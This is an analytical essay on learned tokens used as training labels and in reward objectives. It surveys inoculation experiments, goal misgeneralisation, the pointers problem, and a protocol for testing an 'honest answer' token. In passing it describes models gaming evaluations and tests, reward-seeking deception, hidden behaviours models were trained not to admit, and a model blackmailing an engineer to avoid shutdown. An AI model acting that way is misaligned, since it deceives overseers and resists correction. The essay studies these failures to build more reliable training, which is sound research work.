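Even a high score on these tests wouldn't rule out a shortcut feature, as the harassment pairs illustrate. Each pair contained a toxic reply and a civil version written by a language model, so the two replies differed in register as well as toxicity. Africa and Holmes take the weak naming scores as a sign that training never separated register from toxicity. The difference in register is a real flaw, but the scores are poor evidence of its effect, because a token that meant only "rough register" could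 distinguish these pairs perfectly well. Rude replies in polished prose and civil ones in rough prose would directly test whether the token tracks register or toxicity.

The accuracy score also partly measures practice with the questions. When Africa and Holmes replaced *w* with the English description of reckless advice, the frozen models averaged only 0.40 to 0.77 across the question forms. The models could presumably interpret the phrase but had little practice giving it as a name. After training on the same pairs, they scored 1.00 with the description.

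### What the token does before and after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, only Qwen described the sports token with words related to recklessness, such as "risky" and "careless". The token's effect on behaviour was also small. Africa and Holmes measured how much a system prompt raised the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one. The English label multiplied these odds by about 55 to 1.2 million. The learned token multiplied them by 2 to 5 on Qwen and had no effect on Gemma. On OLMo it had some effect, but so did any other one-word prompt, including "thing".

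This test may understate what the token could do, because the token had never appeared alone as a system prompt during training. A request for "a *w* answer" would have been closer to the training examples. But the fine-tuning also uses the token alone, so the result is still relevant to how the label works there. In the simplified account of inoculation, multiplying the odds by five raises a 1% probability to about 5%, which lowers the training pressure only from 0.99 to 0.95. The token therefore can't be working mainly by making reckless answers likely.

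Fine-tuning seems to create most of the connection. After fine-tuning, adding the token raised the log-odds of a reckless answer by 32 to 72, compared with at most 1.6 on the frozen Qwen. The clean examples probably help, because they show the model that answers without the token are safe. The meaningless labels that failed in experiments by Tan et al. and O'Brien et al. had no clean examples alongside them.

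An untrained token can partly keep bad behaviour out of a model's ordinary answers. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned the models with a token that was still an exact copy of "thing". On sports and finance, leakage (the average danger of the model's ordinary answers, from 0 to 1) was 0.152, compared with 0.129 for trained tokens and 0.126 for the English label with the same clean examples. Training the token's meaning lowered leakage in all six combinations of model and topic, but in three of them the difference was within the variation between runs. Training mattered more on a programming task, where leakage was 4 to 11 times as high with untrained tokens that had random embeddings as with trained ones.

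Fine-tuning can also make a token carry associations with behaviour it was not meant to label. Africa and Holmes examined which words the token's activations made more likely in the fine-tuned models. In Qwen, these included "modern" and Chinese expressions for "originates from" and "began with". In OLMo, they included "originated" and "Began". Such words could introduce a passage of historical background, which the model was supposed to keep producing without the token. In 90 answers to questions about the token, the fine-tuned Qwen gave "modern" five times and "reckless" three times.

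OLMo lost part of the useful behaviour when trained with the token. Only 26.5% of its answers about finance included any history, compared with 53.3% after training with the English label and the same clean examples. With the token and fewer clean examples, the figure was 7.8%. A clean answer with historical background is a counterexample to the idea that *w* means history, which may be why adding more of them helped.

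Africa and Holmes also tried to solve the problem at an earlier stage, by including equal amounts of history on both sides of the contrast pairs. This should have taught the models that the token had nothing to do with history, but they then kept less history, and only 16% to 21% of OLMo's answers included any. Africa and Holmes don't explain why. Balancing a feature in the contrast pairs evidently doesn't guarantee it will stay out of the token's meaning during later training.

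### Equally accurate tokens with different effects

A token's accuracy on the question forms poorly predicted how well it worked as a label. The table gives Qwen's results for four traits. The last three columns show how much of the unwanted behaviour remained in ordinary use after fine-tuning. The figures for gaming an evaluation and for harassment are scores from 0 to 100, and the others are percentages.

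| Trait | Token's accuracy | No label | English label | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming an evaluation | 0.83 | 78.4 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Writing code that passes only the given test | 0.90–0.98 | 96.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.90 | 29.8 | 20.1 | 27.4 |
| Harassment | 0.77 | 24.7 | 17.2 | 20.2 |

The token for agreeing with wrong answers was more accurate than the one for gaming an evaluation, but it had almost no effect as a label. Africa and Holmes found that the model had learned to agree with users even without the token. Perhaps the label never became necessary for that behaviour, though this does little to explain the failure.

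Tokens for the same trait could differ too. Africa and Holmes tried four tokens for the coding task on Qwen, all trained the same way, with accuracies between 0.90 and 0.98. After fine-tuning, the model's leakage (here, the share of new problems on which it wrote code for only the given test) ranged from 0.044 to 0.137. Two tokens with the same accuracy, 0.90, gave leakage of 0.048 and 0.137. Repeating the fine-tuning with the same token changed the result by only 0.014, so most of the difference must come from something about the tokens that the six question forms had not detected.

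For sports and finance, three tokens per model gave nearly the same leakage, with differences of at most 0.011. Africa and Holmes also used measurements on the frozen model to predict which of these tokens would work better. They were right in four of six cases, little better than guessing.

OLMo's sports token is the clearest case of a token that worked without an understandable meaning. Its embedding stayed close to the embedding of "thing", with a cosine of 0.77, and OLMo described it as an "entity" or "object". After fine-tuning, however, it produced activations far from those of about 1,040 ordinary prompts, and leakage was 0.216, compared with 0.287 for the untrained copy of "thing". A token can therefore work as a label without meaning the trait in English. The model only has to be able to associate it reliably with the bad examples, and can learn much of that association after the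 token's own training has finished.

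## Testing a token's meaning before using it in an objective

A label can work without a clear meaning because the developer removes it before anyone uses the model. But a token in an objective stays, and the system keeps pursuing whatever the token represents. A mistake about the token's meaning that would elsewhere spoil one picture or reply therefore affects everything the system does.

### How a token could enter an objective

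The simplest way to use a token in an objective is to put it in an instruction. Experiments have already done this with prompts such as "Give me a *w* answer" and problems containing one of Berthon and colleagues' skill tokens, but the model only had to give single replies. An agent that spends hours on an instruction such as "keep the project's records *w*" would apply the token in many more situations, few of them like the training examples.

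A developer could also use the token in a question to a model that scores outputs. The score of an output $y$ would be

$$r(y)=p_\theta\big(\text{yes}\mid q_w(y)\big)$$

where $q_w(y)$ is the question "Is the following reply *w*?" followed by $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the scoring model's frozen weights. Training would then push a second model to produce outputs with a high $r(y)$. Developers already train models on scores from other models, and Africa and Holmes trained tokens on yes-or-no questions of this kind. But they used those tokens as labels and not as a source of reward, so the combination is best treated as a proposal.

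Systems that infer a goal from demonstrations also exist. Netanyahu and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling*, first trained a diffusion model on recorded behaviour, pairing each recording with a vector that described the task. They then froze the model, gave it three to five demonstrations of a new task without a description, and searched for the task vector that made those demonstrations most likely:

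$$\tilde c=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\log G_\theta(\tau\mid c,s_0)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a demonstrated sequence of states, $s_0$ is its starting state and $G_\theta$ is the frozen model. The method applies Textual Inversion to behaviour instead of images. The resulting vector does not correspond to any text a person could type, so it is closer to a soft prompt than to a word.

In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to push a green circle to an orange triangle on a table. The new task was to do this with both objects lying on a book. The arm succeeded 55% of the time with a vector learned from demonstrations, compared with 15% with the vector for ordinary pushing, which often made it push the book. In a simulated task of arranging objects, learned vectors produced the right new arrangement 82% of the time. Accuracy was only 44% for placing objects in a circle, perhaps because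 this task differed most from the training tasks.

Netanyahu and colleagues also had an agent learn to go to a red bowl. The demonstrations worked as contrast pairs because the other object was a green bowl or a red sphere, so neither "go to something red" nor "go to a bowl" would explain them all. Ordinary recordings of people at work would rarely separate the possible goals this clearly.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

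A trained system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for a goal its developers didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

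When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level generalized to coins placed anywhere.

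Developers can easily misjudge which feature a system will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The children in Landau, Smith and Jones's experiments would probably have matched by shape and chosen the red line.

Later work on CoinRun shows how hard the mistake can be to see. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, but without the baseline, its score might look like partial success. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its performance,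 but with the methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, and that state seemed not to represent the coin at all.

These agents were small networks that learned a game from scratch. A large language model was trained on a lot of text about honesty, so it has more to draw on when learning a token for honesty than the CoinRun agent had when learning about coins. In both cases, though, the training examples fit two goals equally well, and a more capable system that learns the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively.

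### Goals that nobody can observe

In CoinRun, anyone can see whether the agent got the coin. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth discusses a harder case in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they can only infer, such as whether other people are happy. In a statistical model of the world, these are latent variables, which help explain the observations but are never observed. Wentworth argues that what people want depends on the true values of these variables, not on our estimates of them.

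Let $X$ be the latent variables, $u(X)$ how good the situation really is, and $o$ what a person has seen of it. Even a perfectly rational person can then give a learning system only

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid o]$$

which is an estimate. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in several of them, but only a few of the pictures show mass graves. The person ranks those few low, and the AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

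A token for honesty has the same problem. If people label replies by how honest they look, every label fits both "honest" and "looks honest to the labeller", and adding labels of the same kind can't separate the two meanings. A system rewarded for looking honest could improve its score by deceiving people more skilfully.

Wentworth also asks what it would mean for a variable in a person's model of the world to correspond to something in an AI's model. Some variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, correspond to nothing, even if someone values them. Trees are a more hopeful case because they form a repeating pattern that helps with prediction, so even an alien would probably have some concept of them. It's unclear where honesty falls between these. Wentworth has since worked on a mathematical theory of such shared concepts, but *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says the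 theory still has too few precisely worked examples.

### The eight cases compared

Each of the eight cases has a result that looks like success and another that casts doubt on it:

| Case | Encouraging result | Result of a further test |
|---|---|---|
| Children who heard "chromium" once | 8 of 19 picked the right colour | 6 of 20 who had never heard the word also picked it |
| New words learned from a few sentences | Llama-3 matched 78% of sentences to the right word | It still matched 70% with the word deleted |
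| Textual Inversion with a CLIP encoder | 98% of pictures showed the right object | 12% showed the right setting, against 10% for guessing |
| Soft prompts read by their nearest words | A prompt graded film reviews with 92% accuracy | Its nearest words could almost exactly match an unrelated text |
| Soft prompts described by the model | Two prompts reproduced the effect of "Be concise." | The model could properly describe only one of them |
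| Neologism learning | Tokens produced 92% of the intended change on average | A description asking for random strings beat the token for wrong answers |
| Tokens learned from definitions or tasks | A token for inverse parity scored 99% with one new operation | It scored 0% with two others |
| Labels for bad behaviour | Two tokens scored 0.90 on questions about a trait | One let through almost three times as much of the behaviour |

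No single test exposed all of these problems. Some required a control without the word, some a new combination, and some a second token trained in the same way.

### What the tests can rule out

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* derives several tests for concepts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory. A learned token needs its own tests because a developer can know exactly which examples it was trained on and can train it again.

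Testing a token on held-out examples can show that it has no effect or works only on its training items. Llama-3's 78% also came from new sentences, so a good held-out score doesn't rule out a shortcut such as topic.

Contrast pairs can rule out a shortcut if someone has thought of it and managed to separate it from the concept. Africa and Holmes' harassment pairs, for example, could not separate toxicity from rough language. Subliminal learning limits this method further, because people can't write pairs for a feature they can't see.

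*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* distinguishes a word from "a binary flag", and negation and combination test which of the two a token resembles. A token that only switches on a style should fail when a request contains "not *w*" or a second token. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues' original tokens partly passed, but they were only about half as effective in pairs. These scores can mislead. The inverse-parity token's 99% was probably luck, and an embedding that is too long can cause a bad score even when the token's meaning is right, as with Textual Inversion in CLIP.

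If the token will score outputs, recognition is the most relevant test. It can rule out tokens trained only to produce a behaviour on request, most of which failed it in Africa and Holmes' pilot. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a pass is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. An exam can test a student's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways. A model that misunderstands a concept in other ways could answer those questions correctly. A developer who writes recognition questions to catch human mistakes could therefore miss the mistakes a model makes with a trained token.

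Self-descriptions are most useful for suggesting shortcuts that nobody had listed. If a model repeatedly describes *w* replies as short, the developer should write pairs that separate honesty from brevity. If the model never mentions a shortcut, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that a model asked directly about trained vectors usually described them as the space character they had started from, even though the vectors helped it find objects in pictures. Hu and colleagues found that a model asked to repeat a hidden prompt sometimes repeated the user's instruction instead. Plug-in evaluation can rule out descriptions that have no effect on behaviour, but not misleading ones such as the instruction to write random strings.

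Comparing internal features can show that two tokens with the same effect work differently, and it can suggest an unintended meaning. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* trained one soft prompt to imitate the tone of a brooding narrator. The soft prompt activated a feature for first-person and literary writing that the original steering vector did not, and features for proper names were also prominent. The soft prompt may have come to mean "become a particular character", which would fit the invented names in the model's descriptions. However, the autoencoders used to identify such features are often unreliable for trained vectors.

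Retraining from another seed or starting word shows how much of the meaning the examples determine. Berthon and colleagues' inverse-parity token, for example, could no longer combine with subtraction at all when it started from random numbers. The training wording matters too. Hewitt and colleagues' token for frequent use of "like" closed 103% of the gap after training on one wording, but only 62% after training on sixteen. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run uses the same examples and frozen model and can inherit the same bias from them, as in the two-number example.

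### A worked example: "honest answer"

Suppose a developer wants the token *w* to mean "honest answer" and plans to reward a model for replies that a scoring model classifies as *w*. The developer first needs to define an honest answer, for example as one that says what the speaker's information supports and isn't meant to leave a false impression. Under this definition, an honest answer can be false if the speaker's information was wrong.

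The labels should depend on more than how a reply looks, so the labellers need to see what the speaker knew. For example, a user asks a coding assistant whether a program passed its tests, and the assistant has run 40 tests and has the log. In the table below, the log lists three failures except where noted.

| Likely shortcut | Honest reply without it | Dishonest reply with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious wording | "Three of the 40 tests failed." | "It's hard to be certain, but they all seem to have passed." |
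| Brevity | A paragraph that explains each failure | "All passed." |
| Bad news (the log lists no failures) | "All 40 tests passed." | "I'm afraid three of the tests failed." |
| Truth (the log is wrong, and the assistant doesn't know) | "Three tests failed." | "All 40 tests passed." |
| Agreement with the log (it lists no failures, but the assistant knows it is out of date) | "The log shows no failures, but it's for an older version." | "The log shows that all 40 tests passed." |

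The developer also needs pairs that differ only in honesty. The best of these keep the reply identical and change the log. "All 40 tests passed" is honest after a log with no failures and dishonest after a log with three. A token that responds only to the reply's style must give both the same score, so it can't beat chance on these pairs, even if nobody has identified the style it responds to.

The next step is to set the pass marks, before training begins. The numbers here are one reasonable choice:

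| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| 300 new pairs for each shortcut, and 300 with the same reply and different logs | The honest item scores higher in every pair |
| The same pairs with an untrained copy of the starting word | The score is close to 50%; otherwise the pairs or the starting word need changing |
| Requests for a *w* answer when the user would welcome a lie | At least as many honest replies as "Give me an honest answer" produces, with similar length and wording |
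| "Not *w*", and *w* combined with other requests | Within 5 percentage points of the English phrase |
| Self-descriptions from the model | Every feature they mention has its own pairs |
| Retraining with five seeds from each of three starting words | No token makes more than three errors in any set of 300 |

The English phrase matters as a comparison because the frozen model may be unable to do some of the tasks. If it can't tell an outdated log from a current one, even a perfect token will fail those pairs.

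Retraining also produces fifteen tokens that the developer can compare on thousands of unlabelled replies. Apart from random variation, tokens that fit the same examples can differ only in ways the examples don't rule out. The replies on which their results differ most are therefore a good place to look for shortcuts that nobody has listed.

This covers only situations where there is a record of what the speaker knew. When a model explains its own reasons for a decision, there is no such record, so Wentworth's problem is still entirely unsolved there.

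### What 300 clean tests prove

If a token's true error rate is $p$, it passes 300 independent tests without an error with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If none of the 300 pairs fails, the test shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This holds only if the tests are independent, and only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If the 300 pairs consist of ten variations on each of 30 ideas, and all ten variations succeed or fail together, the bound rises to about 10%.

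Training new tokens until one passes also weakens the result. A token with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the developer trains 20 such tokens, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

An error rate of 1% might be acceptable if people only read the replies. But suppose a system generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. About ten will be misjudged, and the probability of at least one is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. The system may then select a misjudged reply far more often than 1% of the time, because a dishonest reply that triggers the token strongly can outscore every honest one. Keeping the chance that any candidate is misjudged below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.005%, and showing that would take about 58,000 tests with no errors.

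Training for reward makes the problem worse because it shifts the model towards outputs unlike those in the tests. A 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's essay with the same main title, *The Pointers Problem*, uses Goodhart's law to argue that an approximate measure of human values is almost never good enough to optimise. How accurate the measure must be presumably depends on how much it is optimised, since picking the best of four replies is much less risky than training on millions.

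### When the test becomes part of the training

Anthropic's work on its Claude models suggests that when a token fails some pairs, adding similar pairs to the training data can improve the test result more than the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned the model's weights and added no new token, but the testing problem is the same.

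Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by the scores of a preference model, which Anthropic used to reward good replies, worked even less well. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of behaviour in this setting. A scoring model that uses a learned token might fail in the same way.

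Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethical obligations reduced the rate to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

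Training on a very different set of conversations, in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them, brought the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a broader assessment. These results are better evidence of a general change because the conversations gave the model no practice at the test itself.

To test the token *w*, the developer should keep a set of pairs that nobody uses to improve it. These pairs should come from different writers and cover different subjects than the pairs used to improve the token. Once the developer has used them to fix a problem, they no longer count as a test.

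### Models trained to explain themselves

Self-descriptions would be more useful if models were better at giving them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe a language model's internal vectors. They took features of Llama-3.1-8B from a sparse autoencoder, each paired with a description of the text that activated it. They then trained a copy of Llama to produce each description when the feature's vector replaced a word's embedding in its input.

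The trained copy's descriptions of new features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. The untrained model scored 40, even with the best of five attempts, and copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 59. A Qwen model of similar size, trained for the same job, scored 70, so a model seems to have some advantage in describing itself.

This training used descriptions based on what the vectors actually responded to. This addresses a weakness of Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator, which learned to name the task that people had intended. But the trained copy's advantage over the untrained model was smaller on less familiar vectors. On complete activations instead of single features, the trained copy scored 50 on a different measure, and the untrained model scored 43. A learned token's embedding may be even less familiar.

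Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question depended on a hint such as "Hint: B". The trained model's explanations were completely right 83% of the time, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The researchers still warn that such explanations "must always be validated" by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Very little training may be enough. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues keep the language model frozen and train only an adapter that rescales and shifts a vector before the model reads it. The simplest adapter has one more parameter than the vector has entries. Untrained methods are sensitive to the vector's norm, and a trained scale can correct for that. This could help with learned tokens, whose embeddings often have unusually large norms.

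In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They gave hundreds of copies of a model known habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context, and trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy report its own. They then tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method.

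The failures matter more for an objective. One model had 52 habits that served a single hidden goal, getting high scores from a reward model. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never the goal. It also produced many false reports. When applied to models without implanted behaviour, it tended to describe habits from its own training data. A developer who used such an adapter to interpret *w* would therefore also need to test it on an untrained token, as Africa and Holmes did with "thing".

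A version for learned tokens could start with tokens that researchers deliberately gave shortcut meanings. If an adapter trained on some of these tokens could name the shortcuts in the rest, its description of *w* would be much more credible.

### The case for ordinary words

A developer could avoid many of these problems by using the word "honest" in the objective instead of a learned token. The model learned the word's meaning from a vast amount of text rather than from a few hundred examples by one team. Other people can also read the objective and challenge it. There is little evidence that learned tokens give better control, since for concepts that English can express, the tokens mostly did about as well as a written instruction or label.

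What a model learns from ordinary language can also carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail in the test fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about such scenarios.

A familiar word can mislead people about what a model has learned. They see "honest" and assume that the model means what they mean by it, but nobody has tested this. Gemma barely responded to a request for a "lengthy" answer, and Llama usually corrected pupils explicitly when told to use "recasting". A name can also limit where good behaviour applies. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one of their scenarios when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had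 another name.

A goal can also be easier to show than to describe. When Netanyahu and colleagues used written descriptions of their new object arrangements, the model got only 20% right, compared with 82% for vectors learned from demonstrations. But that model had learned from descriptions of a few simple tasks, so the comparison may understate what a large language model could do with the same descriptions.

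A more basic objection is that a model can understand a word or token, such as "honest", without aiming for what it describes. If training rewards the model whenever a person presses a button, it may understand exactly what the person wants and still aim only to get the button pressed. Writing the objective in English doesn't solve this, because the reward still depends on how someone or something judges each reply.

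A developer can also use the pairs about the test log to test the English phrase, by replacing *w* with "an honest answer", running the same 300 tests for each shortcut, and counting the errors. Unless the token leads to clearly fewer errors, there is little reason to use it instead of a phrase that other people can read.
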